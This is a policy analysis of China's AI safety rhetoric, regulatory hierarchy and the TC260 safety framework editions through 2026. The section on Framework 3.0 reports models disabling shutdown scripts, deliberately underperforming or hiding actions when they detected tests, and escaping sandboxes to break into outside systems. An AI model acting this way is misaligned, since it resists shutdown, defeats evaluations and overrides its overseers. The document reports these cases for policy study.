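# China's international AI safety messaging and its domestic AI development drive

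## Who speaks for China on AI, and what the official terms mean

China and the United States lead the development of the most capable AI systems. Chinese leaders warn foreign audiences that AI could escape human control. At home, the state pushes AI into every industry, and Chinese companies publish powerful models for anyone to download. Analysts disagree about whether the warnings express a concern that Beijing will make sacrifices to address, a diplomatic position, or something else.

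On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour). Moonshot promised to publish the parameters on 27 July, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). On 17 July Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. His address, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), called on countries both to ensure that AI is "always under human control" and to "encourage open source". Xinhua, the state news agency, announced the model from Shanghai the same day in *Chinese company releases world's largest open-source AI model* (2026). DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments published at Stanford, called the release "seemingly coordinated" with the conference but offered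 no evidence beyond the timing.

The two events came from different actors, a company (Moonshot) and a head of state (Xi). How far the events conflict depends on who decides what in the Chinese system, which documents are binding, and what the Chinese terms for "safe" and "control" mean.

### The bodies that speak

The Chinese Communist Party holds the real political power, even when a state body signs the document. Matt Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, maps the system as it stood after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, and warns that parts of his map are informed speculation because outsiders can barely see the turf wars. Xi, the Politburo and a set of party commissions are at the top. They give direction and approval but rarely write the rules. They want both growth and control. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China’s AI Policy at the Crossroads*, argue that the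 leadership loosens control when China seems to be falling behind in technology and tightens it when it feels that China is strong.

The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, issues the major development plans. It published the first national AI plan in 2017. In August 2025 it published AI Plus, a programme to spread AI through the economy, society and government by 2035.

Most of the binding rules come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It is also the office of a party commission chaired by Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, so it is close to the top leadership. Sheehan writes that for most of the past five years the CAC worried about political content, meaning whether algorithms and chatbots would disrupt the party's control of what people read online. Over the past two years or so, it has also taken on psychological harm, AI-enabled cyberattacks and agents (AI systems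 that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). A standards committee under the CAC, National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), turns broad concerns into technical tests. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that in March 2026 TC260 set up a working group for AI safety.

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is China's economic planning agency and favors growth. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the leadership apparently asked it to coordinate AI policy across the ministries. The leadership did not announce this, and Sheehan cannot say how well the coordination works. The NDRC also leads the implementation of AI Plus. Sheehan has also heard that it oversees the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), the network that Beijing presents abroad as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

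The CAC and the NDRC have conflicting priorities, which shaped the 2023 generative AI rule. In April of that year, the CAC published a draft that required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in all training data and outputs, which no developer could have achieved. Scholars objected in public, and companies, especially Baidu, lobbied in private. The final July version was less strict, and the NDRC signed it second, after the CAC and before five other agencies. Singer and Sheehan treat signature order as a measure of influence in Beijing that affects budgets and careers.

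Four more ministries matter here:

- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) wants AI in factories and products. It co-signs the CAC's rules, and its institutes do much of the testing.
- The Ministry of Commerce handles export controls.
- The Ministry of Foreign Affairs runs AI diplomacy, through its Department of Arms Control, and promotes global governance centred on the United Nations.
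- The Ministry of State Security, the foreign intelligence service, takes part in testing for cyber vulnerabilities and looks at AI as a contest with adversaries.

These bodies can talk differently about what they all call AI safety, as three statements from September 2026 show. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, urged vigilance about frontier models that break out of their test environments, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, named American models as a danger to China's critical infrastructure. Two days later a foreign ministry spokesman called on all countries to build a common framework, according to PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

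Foreigners mostly hear the last of these voices. Sheehan notes that the officials best placed to talk to Americans often have little power at home, while those with power have little experience of talking to outsiders or little interest in it. The foreign ministry's statements are good evidence of what China wants other governments to believe, but the CAC is a better source on what Chinese companies have to do.

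### Which documents bind anyone

English-language reports are an unreliable guide to how much authority a Chinese document carries. In May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued a joint text on AI agents. The Standard, carrying a Reuters report, called it both "policy" and "rules", while The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), another version of the same report, called it "guidelines". "Opinions", the usual translation of *yijian* (意见), by contrast understates a document's authority, because when the State Council issues opinions it is instructing the ministries and provinces below it.

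Official Chinese texts on AI can be ranked by political weight or by legal force over companies. A speech by Xi has the most political weight, and a technical framework has among the least. Laws have the most legal force, followed by the rules that ministries and agencies make under them, and then mandatory standards. Everything else affects companies indirectly. The table follows the political order for its first two rows and the legal order after that.

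| Kind of document | Example | What follows from ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's speech | Xi's WAIC address, July 2026 | No legal penalty. Officials put their standing at risk; companies have nothing to obey until an agency writes a rule. |
| State Council opinions | AI Plus, August 2025 | No penalty for companies. Ministries and provinces answer to the State Council for results. |
| Law | Cybersecurity Law | Fines, closure of services, loss of licences. |
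| Departmental rule | Interim Measures for generative AI, July 2023 | Warnings and orders to correct; in serious cases, suspension of the service. |
| Mandatory standard | Labelling standard for AI-generated content, 2025 | The product or service may not go on the market. |
| Recommended standard | Security requirements for generative AI services, in force November 2025 | No penalty as such, but the model may fail the CAC's review. |
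| Non-binding framework | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 | Nothing directly. Regulators may still measure a company against it. |

China has no comprehensive AI law. Its legislators have so far added AI provisions to existing statutes, and AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) found no sign in the legislature's March 2026 session that a general law was imminent. Much AI regulation therefore relies on the Cybersecurity Law, which the legal directory Chambers describes as the backbone of content governance and enforcement. The 2023 departmental rule is also enforced. The CAC and its local branches file and register AI services under it, and the Shanghai branch ran a special enforcement campaign in late 2025, according to the law firm newsletter Bird & Bird's *China TMT* (2025).

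The documents in the lower rows constrain developers more than their names suggest. Chinese standards are coded GB if mandatory and GB/T if recommended, and the security requirements for generative AI services are GB/T. On paper, developers can ignore them. But developers must file a public chatbot with the CAC before launch, and the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and censorship, points out that filing means passing the CAC's standards. A recommended standard can therefore be a requirement for launch in practice.

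The AI Safety Governance Framework, a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures, has less binding force. Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysts called the second edition "not a binding regulatory document" but said it might preview future standards and regulations. In an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law scholar Wen Yuheng described the third edition as guidance that regulators can also use as a standard for assessing companies.

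A leader's words do pass down this hierarchy, sometimes almost verbatim. In April 2025 Xi told a Politburo study session that AI needed monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026, which steers budgets and officials' priorities to 2030, contains nearly the same wording. Xi used it again in Shanghai in July. Two months later, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) copied that sentence of his speech into its principles, along with the clause about keeping AI under human control. Such fast uptake suggests officials took the phrase as an instruction. Yet none of these four texts gives a regulator grounds to fine a company. Counting how often a phrase recurs in Chinese documents therefore measures political attention rather than legal obligation.

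### Safety, security and control

All these texts centre on the word *anquan* (安全). The translation of *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* by Georgetown University's CSET explains that the word covers both safety, or protection from accidental harm, and security, or protection from deliberate harm. An English translator has to choose between the two.

In Shanghai, Xi asked, "当算法参与决策，安全如何保障？" The official English version is "How to ensure security when algorithm is part of decision making?", but "When algorithms take part in decisions, how do we ensure safety?" would be just as faithful, because 安全 can mean either security or safety. "Security" suggests hackers, hostile powers and perhaps subversion, while "safety" suggests a system that does unintended harm, which is the usual worry of AI safety researchers.

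Xi's official translators also varied their wording, translating *anquan* elsewhere in the same address as "secure", "safe" and "safety and security". The same two characters appear as "Safety" in the English title of TC260's framework and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's own name.

The Chinese term also covers the security of the party's rule, a sense that neither "safety" nor "security" conveys well. The China Media Project found that the recommended standard for generative AI lists 31 risks that developers must guard against, starting with violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. In this sense, a chatbot that speaks freely about Taiwan is unsafe. The choice of "safety" or "security" in an English text is therefore weak evidence of whether its drafters had runaway systems in mind. The risks and required measures that the text lists are a better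 guide.

"Controllable" (可控) is also ambiguous. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, writing in the DigiChina forum, notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (失控) is narrower. In the AI safety debate it means AI systems acting outside effective human direction, with no sure way to stop or correct them, but Chinese drafters also use it for smaller accidents. Framework 3.0 applies it to a single robot malfunctioning in a warehouse or on a production line, and the agent policy of May 2026 lists "operational loss of control" next to data poisoning and software flaws. Readers can tell only from context whether an official means a malfunction or an AI system that humans can no longer switch off.

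Xi also spoke of "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险), which some translators render as "intrinsic" and "derivative". Inherent risks arise within AI systems. Secondary risks are the wider effects on society, the environment and ethics. TC260 adds a category for risks in application, including misuse.

Arcesati reads Xi's use of the term "inherent risks" as a possible sign of worry about flaws in model design. TC260 applies the term to models that deceive their evaluators, grab permissions without authorisation or refuse a user's instructions, but it classes the possible escape of AI from human control as a secondary risk, alongside damage to social structures and ethical norms. It also counts as inherent the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off the supply of chips and software. Chinese official usage therefore treats American chip policy as an AI safety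 problem, a classification few Western safety researchers would make.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese officials and state media usually call these models "open source", although strictly that would mean publishing the training code and data too. The weights alone are enough for users to remove a model's safeguards, and the developer cannot update every copy.

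### The main documents, 2017 to 2026

Most of the dates up to mid-2025 follow Singer and Sheehan.

- 2017: New Generation AI Development Plan (State Council)
- March 2022: rules on recommendation algorithms take effect (CAC)
- January 2023: rules on deep synthesis, the Chinese term for deepfakes, take effect (CAC)
- July 2023: Interim Measures for generative AI services (CAC, NDRC and five others)
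- October 2023: Global AI Governance Initiative (Xi)
- July 2024: decision of the party's Third Plenum
- September 2024: AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 (TC260)
- December 2024: AI safety commitments by Chinese companies
- March 2025: measures on labelling AI-generated content (CAC and others)
- July 2025: Global AI Governance Action Plan
- August 2025: AI Plus opinions (State Council)
- September 2025: AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 (TC260 and CNCERT, the cybersecurity coordination centre)
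- 2025: revision of the Cybersecurity Law, with provisions on AI
- March 2026: 15th Five-Year Plan
- April 2026: AI ethics review measures (MIIT and nine others)
- May 2026: policy on AI agents (CAC, NDRC and MIIT)
- July 2026: Xi's WAIC address; founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body in Shanghai; initiative on the governance of AI agents (CAC); AI Development Cooperation Action Plan (NDRC)
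- September 2026: AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 (TC260)

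## How to tell a real priority from a diplomatic position

Chinese leaders' attention to loss of control over AI doesn't show what they would give up to prevent it. Analysts explain the leaders' warnings in three ways.

- **Priority reading.** Beijing is worried and will pay to act on the worry. Evidence for it includes the growing concern about loss of control that Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found in a Chinese standards roadmap.
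- **Positioning reading.** The statements mainly serve influence, reputation and resistance to US controls. The China Media Project leans this way when it proposes to measure Beijing's promises against "observable safety failures" that remain unresolved.
- **State-control reading.** Beijing is sincere, but the control it wants to keep is chiefly that of the party and state. On this view a rogue AI is a policing problem. Beijing could pull the plug, black out the internet and arrest those responsible, as The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) put it.

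All three hypotheses can be partly true, since a diplomat may be positioning while a regulator is worried. They are still useful because they predict different behavior.

### Why a speech proves so little

Economists use "cheap talk" to mean messages that require no sacrifice, bind nobody and can't be checked. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains when to believe such messages, using the example of an employer who doesn't know whether an applicant is able. Suppose able people enjoy only the demanding job and less able people only the easy one. The applicant then has no reason to lie, so the employer can just ask. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody monitors performance closely, every applicant claims high ability and the employer learns nothing from the answer.

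A statement can distinguish a real priority from a diplomatic position if the speaker would want people to believe it only when it is true, a property Farrell and Rabin call "self-signaling." "China takes loss of control seriously" fails this test, because a government that didn't care would also want the reputation. A claim in some future crisis that a cyberattack came from a runaway agent and not from the army would also fail. But if the two governments are settling which office handles calls in an AI emergency, neither gains by misleading the other, so they can rely on each other's unverified statements.

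Promises about future conduct can be hard to trust even when both sides would benefit from keeping them. Farrell and Rabin illustrate this with two hunters. Both do best if both hunt stag, so a hunter who promises to hunt stag has reason to do so once the other believes him. But a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also wants the other to go after the stag, because that leaves more rabbits. An offer of joint restraint on frontier models seems no easier to trust, because each government gains if the other slows down, whatever it plans to do itself.

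Farrell and Rabin still suspect that talking would help the hunters, and reject the view that cheap talk is always worthless. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) likewise models international crises in which cheap talk from an adversary can change how a state perceives that adversary's intentions.

A recent AI example of cheap talk comes from the Trump–Xi summit in Shenzhen in November 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Without agreed wording, it is hard to hold either leader to it.

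### Signals that cost something

A costly signal is a statement or act that a government would be unlikely to make if it didn't mean it, because it would lose something by doing so. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands, for instance with a public promise that would be embarrassing to break, or sink costs by paying up front, as when they mobilise troops. In his model leaders never bluff with either kind, though he concedes that the logic doesn't hold in every real case.

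*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more kinds of costly signal by separating when the sender bears the cost from whether that cost depends on what the sender does later. CSET's 2023 brief *Decoding Intentions* applied all four kinds to AI, and the examples here come from that brief.

| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
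| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Building test facilities |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Keeping account of how data centres use AI chips |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it can recover the cost by its later conduct | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

Real acts often mix these kinds. A test facility needs staff every year after the building is finished, for example.

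Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a signal is credible only if sending it would harm a dishonest government, even if it would not harm an honest one. A Chinese call for a worldwide slowdown may not meet this test, because Chinese models trail the American frontier and a slowdown could suit Beijing even if it had no interest in safety. Holding back China's own best model would be much better evidence that safety is a real priority.

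It can also be hard to tell why a government has sent a costly signal. CSET lists registration requirements for algorithms as a sunk cost, and China already registers AI services, so by that standard Beijing has sent one. But Chinese regulators use registration to police political content, so the requirement may only show how much the party cares about what chatbots say. Yoder calls this a general weakness of cooperative signals, since the receiver often can't tell which issue motivated them and a government with hostile aims has reason to claim the more flattering motive. The same doubt applies to possible limits on Chinese open-weight models. An expert in the DigiChina forum could not say whether the discussion of limits came from concern about how models behave or from a wish to protect Chinese technology.

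Tying hands, or making a public promise that would hurt a leader to break, may work less well in China than elsewhere. Slantchev notes that scholars usually think democratic leaders have an advantage in doing this because open political competition exposes broken promises. Xi has no opposition party to fear, but foreign governments can still damage his reputation if he breaks a promise.

Even an honest signal can go out of date. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call one version of this the "type shift" problem, in which leaders change or the same leaders come to want different things once they have more power. Yoder adds that a rising state may cooperate only because others still constrain it. But China's leadership tends to tighten control when it feels strong, so a more powerful China might regulate AI more, though perhaps for the party's sake.

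### Six checks

These ideas lead to six checks on China's conduct. "Severe risks" here means loss of control and large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks.

| Check | Priority reading predicts | Positioning reading predicts | State-control reading predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the message the same at home and abroad? | The same warnings in texts for Chinese officials | Stronger warnings to foreigners | Warnings at home, mostly about the party's authority |
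| Where does safety rank in development plans? | It has targets and deadlines, as growth does | General clauses without targets | High where it means political stability |
| Do binding rules cover severe risks? | Mandatory tests for dangerous capabilities | Non-binding frameworks | Strict rules on content and registration |
| Are people and money committed? | Lasting funds and staff for research on severe risks | Small bodies that mostly meet foreigners | Large budgets for monitoring |
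| Is anything given up when safety costs growth or influence? | Some delayed or restricted models | Nothing of value | Growth yields to political control |
| Were comparable past promises kept? | Mostly, even at a cost | When keeping them was cheap | Unless they let outsiders inspect or limit the state |

The fifth check deserves the most weight, because a government that only wanted a reputation for taking AI safety seriously would avoid the sacrifice. The first two deserve less because they concern statements, although statements to Chinese officials have more consequences than statements to a conference, since ministries and provinces may act on them.

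Some actions appear to show that Beijing prioritizes AI safety but are misleading. A strict rule about political content is little evidence of concern about severe risks, and a budget for *anquan*, which means both "safety" and "security", may pay for censors. The reason for a sacrifice also matters. If Beijing withheld a model to keep its technology from rivals, that would not show concern about safety.

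The last check needs evidence from outside AI safety, because most of China's AI safety promises are too recent to have been tested. Commitments on weapons and cyber operations are comparable because they were also tempting to break and hard for others to verify. Patell and Guest argue that a record of restraint helps because it makes others more likely to believe a state and gives that state a reputation to lose.

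### An example in odds

The more likely a piece of evidence is under one reading than under another, the more it should move a judgement toward that reading. The numbers below are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

Suppose the priority and positioning readings are equally likely at first, leaving the state-control reading aside. Suppose also that Xi would give a speech warning of loss of control with probability 0.9 if the priority reading is true and 0.8 if the positioning reading is true. If he gives the speech, the odds for the priority reading are multiplied by 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and its probability rises from 50% to about 53%.

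Starting again from even odds, we can consider whether China requires developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities before release. We might give such a requirement a probability of 0.5 under the priority reading, since even worried governments legislate slowly, and 0.1 under the positioning reading. If the requirement exists, we multiply the odds by 0.5/0.1, and the probability of the priority reading rises to about 83%. If it doesn't, we multiply them by 0.5/0.9, and the probability falls to about 36%. The absence of a requirement is therefore weaker evidence against the priority reading than its presence would be for it.

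The state-control reading would need its own figures. For instance, a rule banning certain political content would be almost certain under all three readings, so finding one should hardly change anyone's mind about which is right.

Officials who copy Xi's wording may not be worried about AI safety themselves, so their statements add almost no evidence. Multiplying the odds by 1.125 for each of ten speeches would wrongly treat each one as fresh evidence, and would raise the probability that safety is a real priority from 50% to about 76%.

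*Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, gathers statements going back to 2017. The list is good evidence that the message has lasted, but like other long lists of encouraging quotations, it contains far fewer independent pieces of evidence than entries.

A new statement is stronger evidence of a real priority when its content or audience is surprising. In November 2026 the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may take it as the journal's own view, and the article did not call for slowing AI development. It should still count for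 more than another official repeating what Xi has said.

### Common errors

Treating the Chinese state as a single mind is a common mistake. The Carnegie Endowment traces CnAISDA to years of work by policy entrepreneurs, including Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner. The association's existence shows that influential people cared about AI safety and that the leadership let them proceed, but it is much weaker evidence of what Xi would sacrifice for it.

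Testing for severe risks and the power to stop a release are better evidence of a real priority than the American-style institutions some observers look for. China could manage these risks through the CAC's filing system and technical standards without building a central institute or asking companies to publish American-style safety policies. For the same reason, an association with "safety" in its name is weak evidence.

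A lack of public information can also mislead. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation" (*Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety*, 2026), while OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into websites. A count of disclosed incidents therefore partly measures willingness to disclose. The absence of a published law is better evidence that no rule exists, because a rule for a whole industry normally has to be public for companies to follow it. However, officials can still give companies instructions in private.

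In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian complains that observers of Chinese AI mistake ambitions for achievements and treat single examples as typical of the whole field. She is writing about claims that China is winning the AI race, but observers can easily make the same mistakes about safety. A plan for an early-warning system may never produce one, and one laboratory's caution doesn't show that the rest of the industry is careful.

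The last error is to hold China to a standard that no other government meets. Trump said in November 2026 that "China has no guardrails", although Beijing has complex rules on how people use AI. He also said that month that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The China Media Project acknowledges that the US has little or no AI regulation, but adds that this doesn't make Beijing's rhetoric any more sincere. That is right, and it makes sense to apply the same six checks to both governments.

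The United States would also struggle to pass some of these tests. Patell and Guest ask how it could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they think this would be difficult if the rivals were certain that only the United States would get such systems. If sincere and insincere governments would both fail a test, China's failure doesn't make it any less likely that China is sincere.

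## What Chinese leaders and agencies have said about losing control of AI

Chinese officials mostly warn each other about losing control of AI in the same terms that they use with foreigners, and some of their strongest language appears in texts for Chinese readers. The state security minister, a partial exception, has written at length about the dangers of AI but does not list loss of control among his six main risks.

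### Leaders' statements before the Shanghai speech

Xi warned the party about AI years before he warned foreign governments. At a Politburo study session in October 2018, he told the party's top leaders to assess and prevent AI's potential risks and to keep the technology safe, reliable and controllable. Party writers still use this passage, which appears near the start of *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026), an essay in People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, about AI as a key variable in national security. But the passage is too general to show worry about loss of control, because "controllable" can mean many things.

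Xi's first major statement on AI risk to a foreign audience was the Global AI Governance Initiative, which he announced at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing in October 2023. *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), from CAICT, a research institute under MIIT, singles out his call to make AI safer, more reliable, more controllable and fairer. The initiative also called on developers to keep AI always under human control, a phrase Xi used again in Shanghai nearly three years later.

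Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first global AI safety summit, in Britain. The signatories, who included the United States and the European Union, warned of "unintended issues of control" and of potentially catastrophic harm from the most capable models. Their warning is more explicit than Xi's initiative but is weak evidence of Chinese concern, because the declaration imposed no obligations and China would have gained little by being the only major AI power to refuse.

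In 2025 the leadership was more specific at home than in front of foreigners. At the Politburo session in April, Xi asked for a system of monitoring, early warning and emergency response, a request that later Chinese documents repeat. In July Premier Li Qiang opened WAIC by saying that the balance between development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society". According to Taipei Times, Li also complained about a shortage of computing power and chips, and warned that technological monopolies would leave AI to a few countries and companies. The most vivid warning at the conference came from a foreign guest, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who compared AI to a tiger cub whose owner has to make sure it won't kill him when it grows up.

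Xi seems to have applied the phrase "loss of control" to technology in general before he applied it to AI. Arcesati writes in the DigiChina forum that Xi raised the danger in a discussion of future technologies at a Politburo study session in January 2026, and that the WAIC speech contains his first known mention of it for AI specifically. He may have mentioned it earlier, because the party publishes only summaries of these sessions. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, also writing in the forum, notes that Xi discussed AI safety more substantially at a national science and technology conference a few days before WAIC, too. Leaders used to leave the subject to the end of their remarks, or cover it in one sentence with other governance topics.

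### The Shanghai speech in Chinese and English

The Straits Times quoted Xi's line from Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control". Xi made a stronger statement in his closing remarks, where he called for better measures to prevent 失控 (loss of control). The word appears only once in the Chinese text of the speech, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (Xi, 2026). The official English text translates the phrase as "forestall loss of control".

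The English version of Xi's sentence is slightly weaker than the Chinese. In Chinese, he said that the faster AI develops, the more promptly safeguards must improve. In English, he says that we must "constantly refine" them while AI advances "at a staggering speed", which loses the link between the pace of the technology and the urgency of the safeguards. Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. He wants the safeguards to keep up with AI, and neither version suggests slowing it down.

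The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' official summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes "always under human control", the objection to "overstretching the national security concept" and the offers of help to developing countries. It omits Xi's only sentence about loss of control, so foreigners who relied on the summary did not see it. The omission suggests that the ministry was not trying to impress foreigners with Xi's fear of runaway AI. Summaries have to cut something, but the ministry's staff evidently did not think this was one of the lines that foreigners most needed to read.

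Xi discussed innovation and open source first and risk second, ahead of cultural diversity and global governance. When discussing risk, he went straight from human control to criticizing countries that put their own security above that of others. He named no country, but he was presumably referring to American technology controls.

Analysts disagree about how much significance to give the speech. Arcesati sees no clear sign that Chinese leaders worry about alignment (whether AI systems pursue what people intend) the way safety researchers abroad do. She points to an essay published in *Qiushi* the day before the speech, which suggests a wider idea of human control that includes preserving human judgement and power where AI is widespread. On this view, people could lose control by relying too much on AI systems, even if those systems always followed instructions.

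Lu attributes the shift to the progress of Chinese models. While Chinese models lagged, decision-makers in Beijing considered the safety of the underlying models a distant problem and thought rules on applications were enough. Now that Chinese models are approaching the frontier, the danger is closer, and Chinese leaders also have more reason to show foreign customers and governments that they share their concerns. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. The speech is not enough to tell, because either a change of mind or a diplomatic calculation would have produced it at about this time.

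State media repeated the warning to Chinese readers. Two days after the speech, Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), the second in a series of commentaries, took its title from Xi's point on risk. In November, People's Daily's *以系统思维筑牢智能时代网络安全人民防线* (2026), an essay on cybersecurity, opened with his questions about thinking machines and algorithms that take part in decisions. State media repeat nearly everything Xi says, so these articles are poor evidence of concern, but they do show that the leadership directed the message at Chinese as well as foreign audiences.

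### Three editions of the safety framework

TC260 described runaway AI in the first AI Safety Governance Framework, released on 9 September 2024, almost two years before Xi is known to have mentioned it. According to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from a European project that follows Chinese standards, the committee wrote the framework to implement Xi's 2023 initiative and to promote consensus among governments, international organisations and companies. The drafters therefore had foreign readers in mind from the start. At home the main audience is business, and AGORA's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policies, classes the framework as applying mainly to the private sector.

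Each edition describes loss of control differently. The first two rows of the table are based on The Straits Times, and the last is based on the Chinese text.

| Edition | What AI might do | How close the danger is |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2024 | Obtain outside resources, replicate itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with humans for control | TC260 cannot rule it out for future AI |
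| 2.0, September 2025 | Make a sudden and unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then obtain resources, replicate itself and seek power | Possible in future, perhaps with little warning |
| 3.0, September 2026 | Improve itself at an accelerating pace; take permissions and outside resources without authorisation; deceive evaluators; refuse instructions | Self-acceleration has begun to appear, and there are reports of models deceiving evaluators and resisting shutdown |

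The leap in the second edition matters because early warning works only if the danger grows slowly enough for regulators to notice. That edition also added "trusted application, preventing loss of control" to the framework's principles. An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, and mentioned the possibility of AI "breaking loose". The commentary appeared ten months or somewhat less before Xi's speech at WAIC.

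In the third edition (2026), TC260 lists an AI obtaining outside resources on its own as a present, ordinary safety problem of models, along with hallucination (confident output that is false). In 2024, the same behaviour was part of a speculative scenario about the future.

The motive also differs. In the 2024 scenario, AI becomes self-aware and seeks power. In this part of the 2026 text, models break rules to finish a task, which is closer to how AI safety researchers usually explain such behaviour. A system with no desire for power may still seek more permissions because they would help it do its job.

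A box in the third edition gives examples, which the drafters attribute to industry reports:

- Some models refused to stop when a user told them to shut down. They altered or disabled the shutdown script and carried on with the task.
- Some models recognised that they were in a test, and then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done in order to get a more favourable evaluation.
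- Models trying to raise their test scores exploited flaws in the test environment, escaped from it and broke into real systems outside.

The drafters conclude that such behaviour could let models evade human intervention, and that it makes safety tests less trustworthy. This is a serious problem for China, which relies on testing before launch. If a model can detect when the regulator is watching, a good result may only show that it behaves well during tests.

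TC260 named no companies or countries in the box. The last example resembles an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, also got past a testing sandbox (an isolated environment for running software safely) at Britain's AI Security Institute in August.

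Wang Lihong of the CAC also warned on 1 September, two weeks before the third edition came out, about models that bypass sandboxes, get around safety boundaries and attack "external real-world production systems". This is so close to TC260's last example that the two statements are probably one piece of evidence about the CAC's views. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists the CAC's data and technology centre among the organisations that drafted the framework, along with research institutes and companies, which confirms the connection.

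The preface warns that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which models help to improve themselves and progress speeds up as a result. It calls for attention and vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control, but it doesn't predict that they will. The warning is still striking because the document comes from a Chinese standards committee that, in 2025, had described a jump in capability only as a future possibility.

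Other parts of the text are less alarming. The principle on preventing loss of control now begins with the misbehaviour of AI agents. This may be because agents are the problem companies face today, or because regulators find it easier to write rules for agents than for threats to humanity. In a separate principle, the drafters still call for timely action against risks to human survival and development, but list these last, after the rights of the public, the public interest and national security. They also call for research into shared norms for handling catastrophic AI risks.

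They are ambiguous about whether innovation or safety comes first. One sentence makes promoting innovation the "first task" (第一要务) and preventing risks the starting point and ultimate aim of governance. But the party has long used "first task" for economic development, so an official who had to choose would have good reason to pick innovation.

The "inherent risks" category also includes foreign export controls, grouped with faulty chips and stolen model weights, so it shows little about worry over rogue AI. A Chinese official who promises to reduce "inherent risks" could mean making models more obedient or buying fewer American chips.

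### The state security minister's six risks

On 13 September, the day before TC260 released the third edition, the CAC's magazine *China Cyberspace* posted an essay with a very different emphasis. Its author was Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. In the excerpts that JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) and Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* reproduce, he gives six risks:

- **Political security.** Hostile forces use deepfakes, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread rumours and stir up conflict. Chen considers this a direct threat to China's political system and ideology.
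- **Cyberattacks.** AI finds software flaws in bulk and links them into automated attacks, so attackers need less skill and money.
- **Spying and leaks.** Foreign intelligence agencies gather data with AI, while careless Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign products.
- **Monopoly.** Countries that lead in AI use blacklists, technology controls and closed models to hold others back.
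- **Social order.** Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and automated decisions for which nobody is clearly responsible are outrunning the law.
- **War.** AI is becoming central on the battlefield, as in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran.

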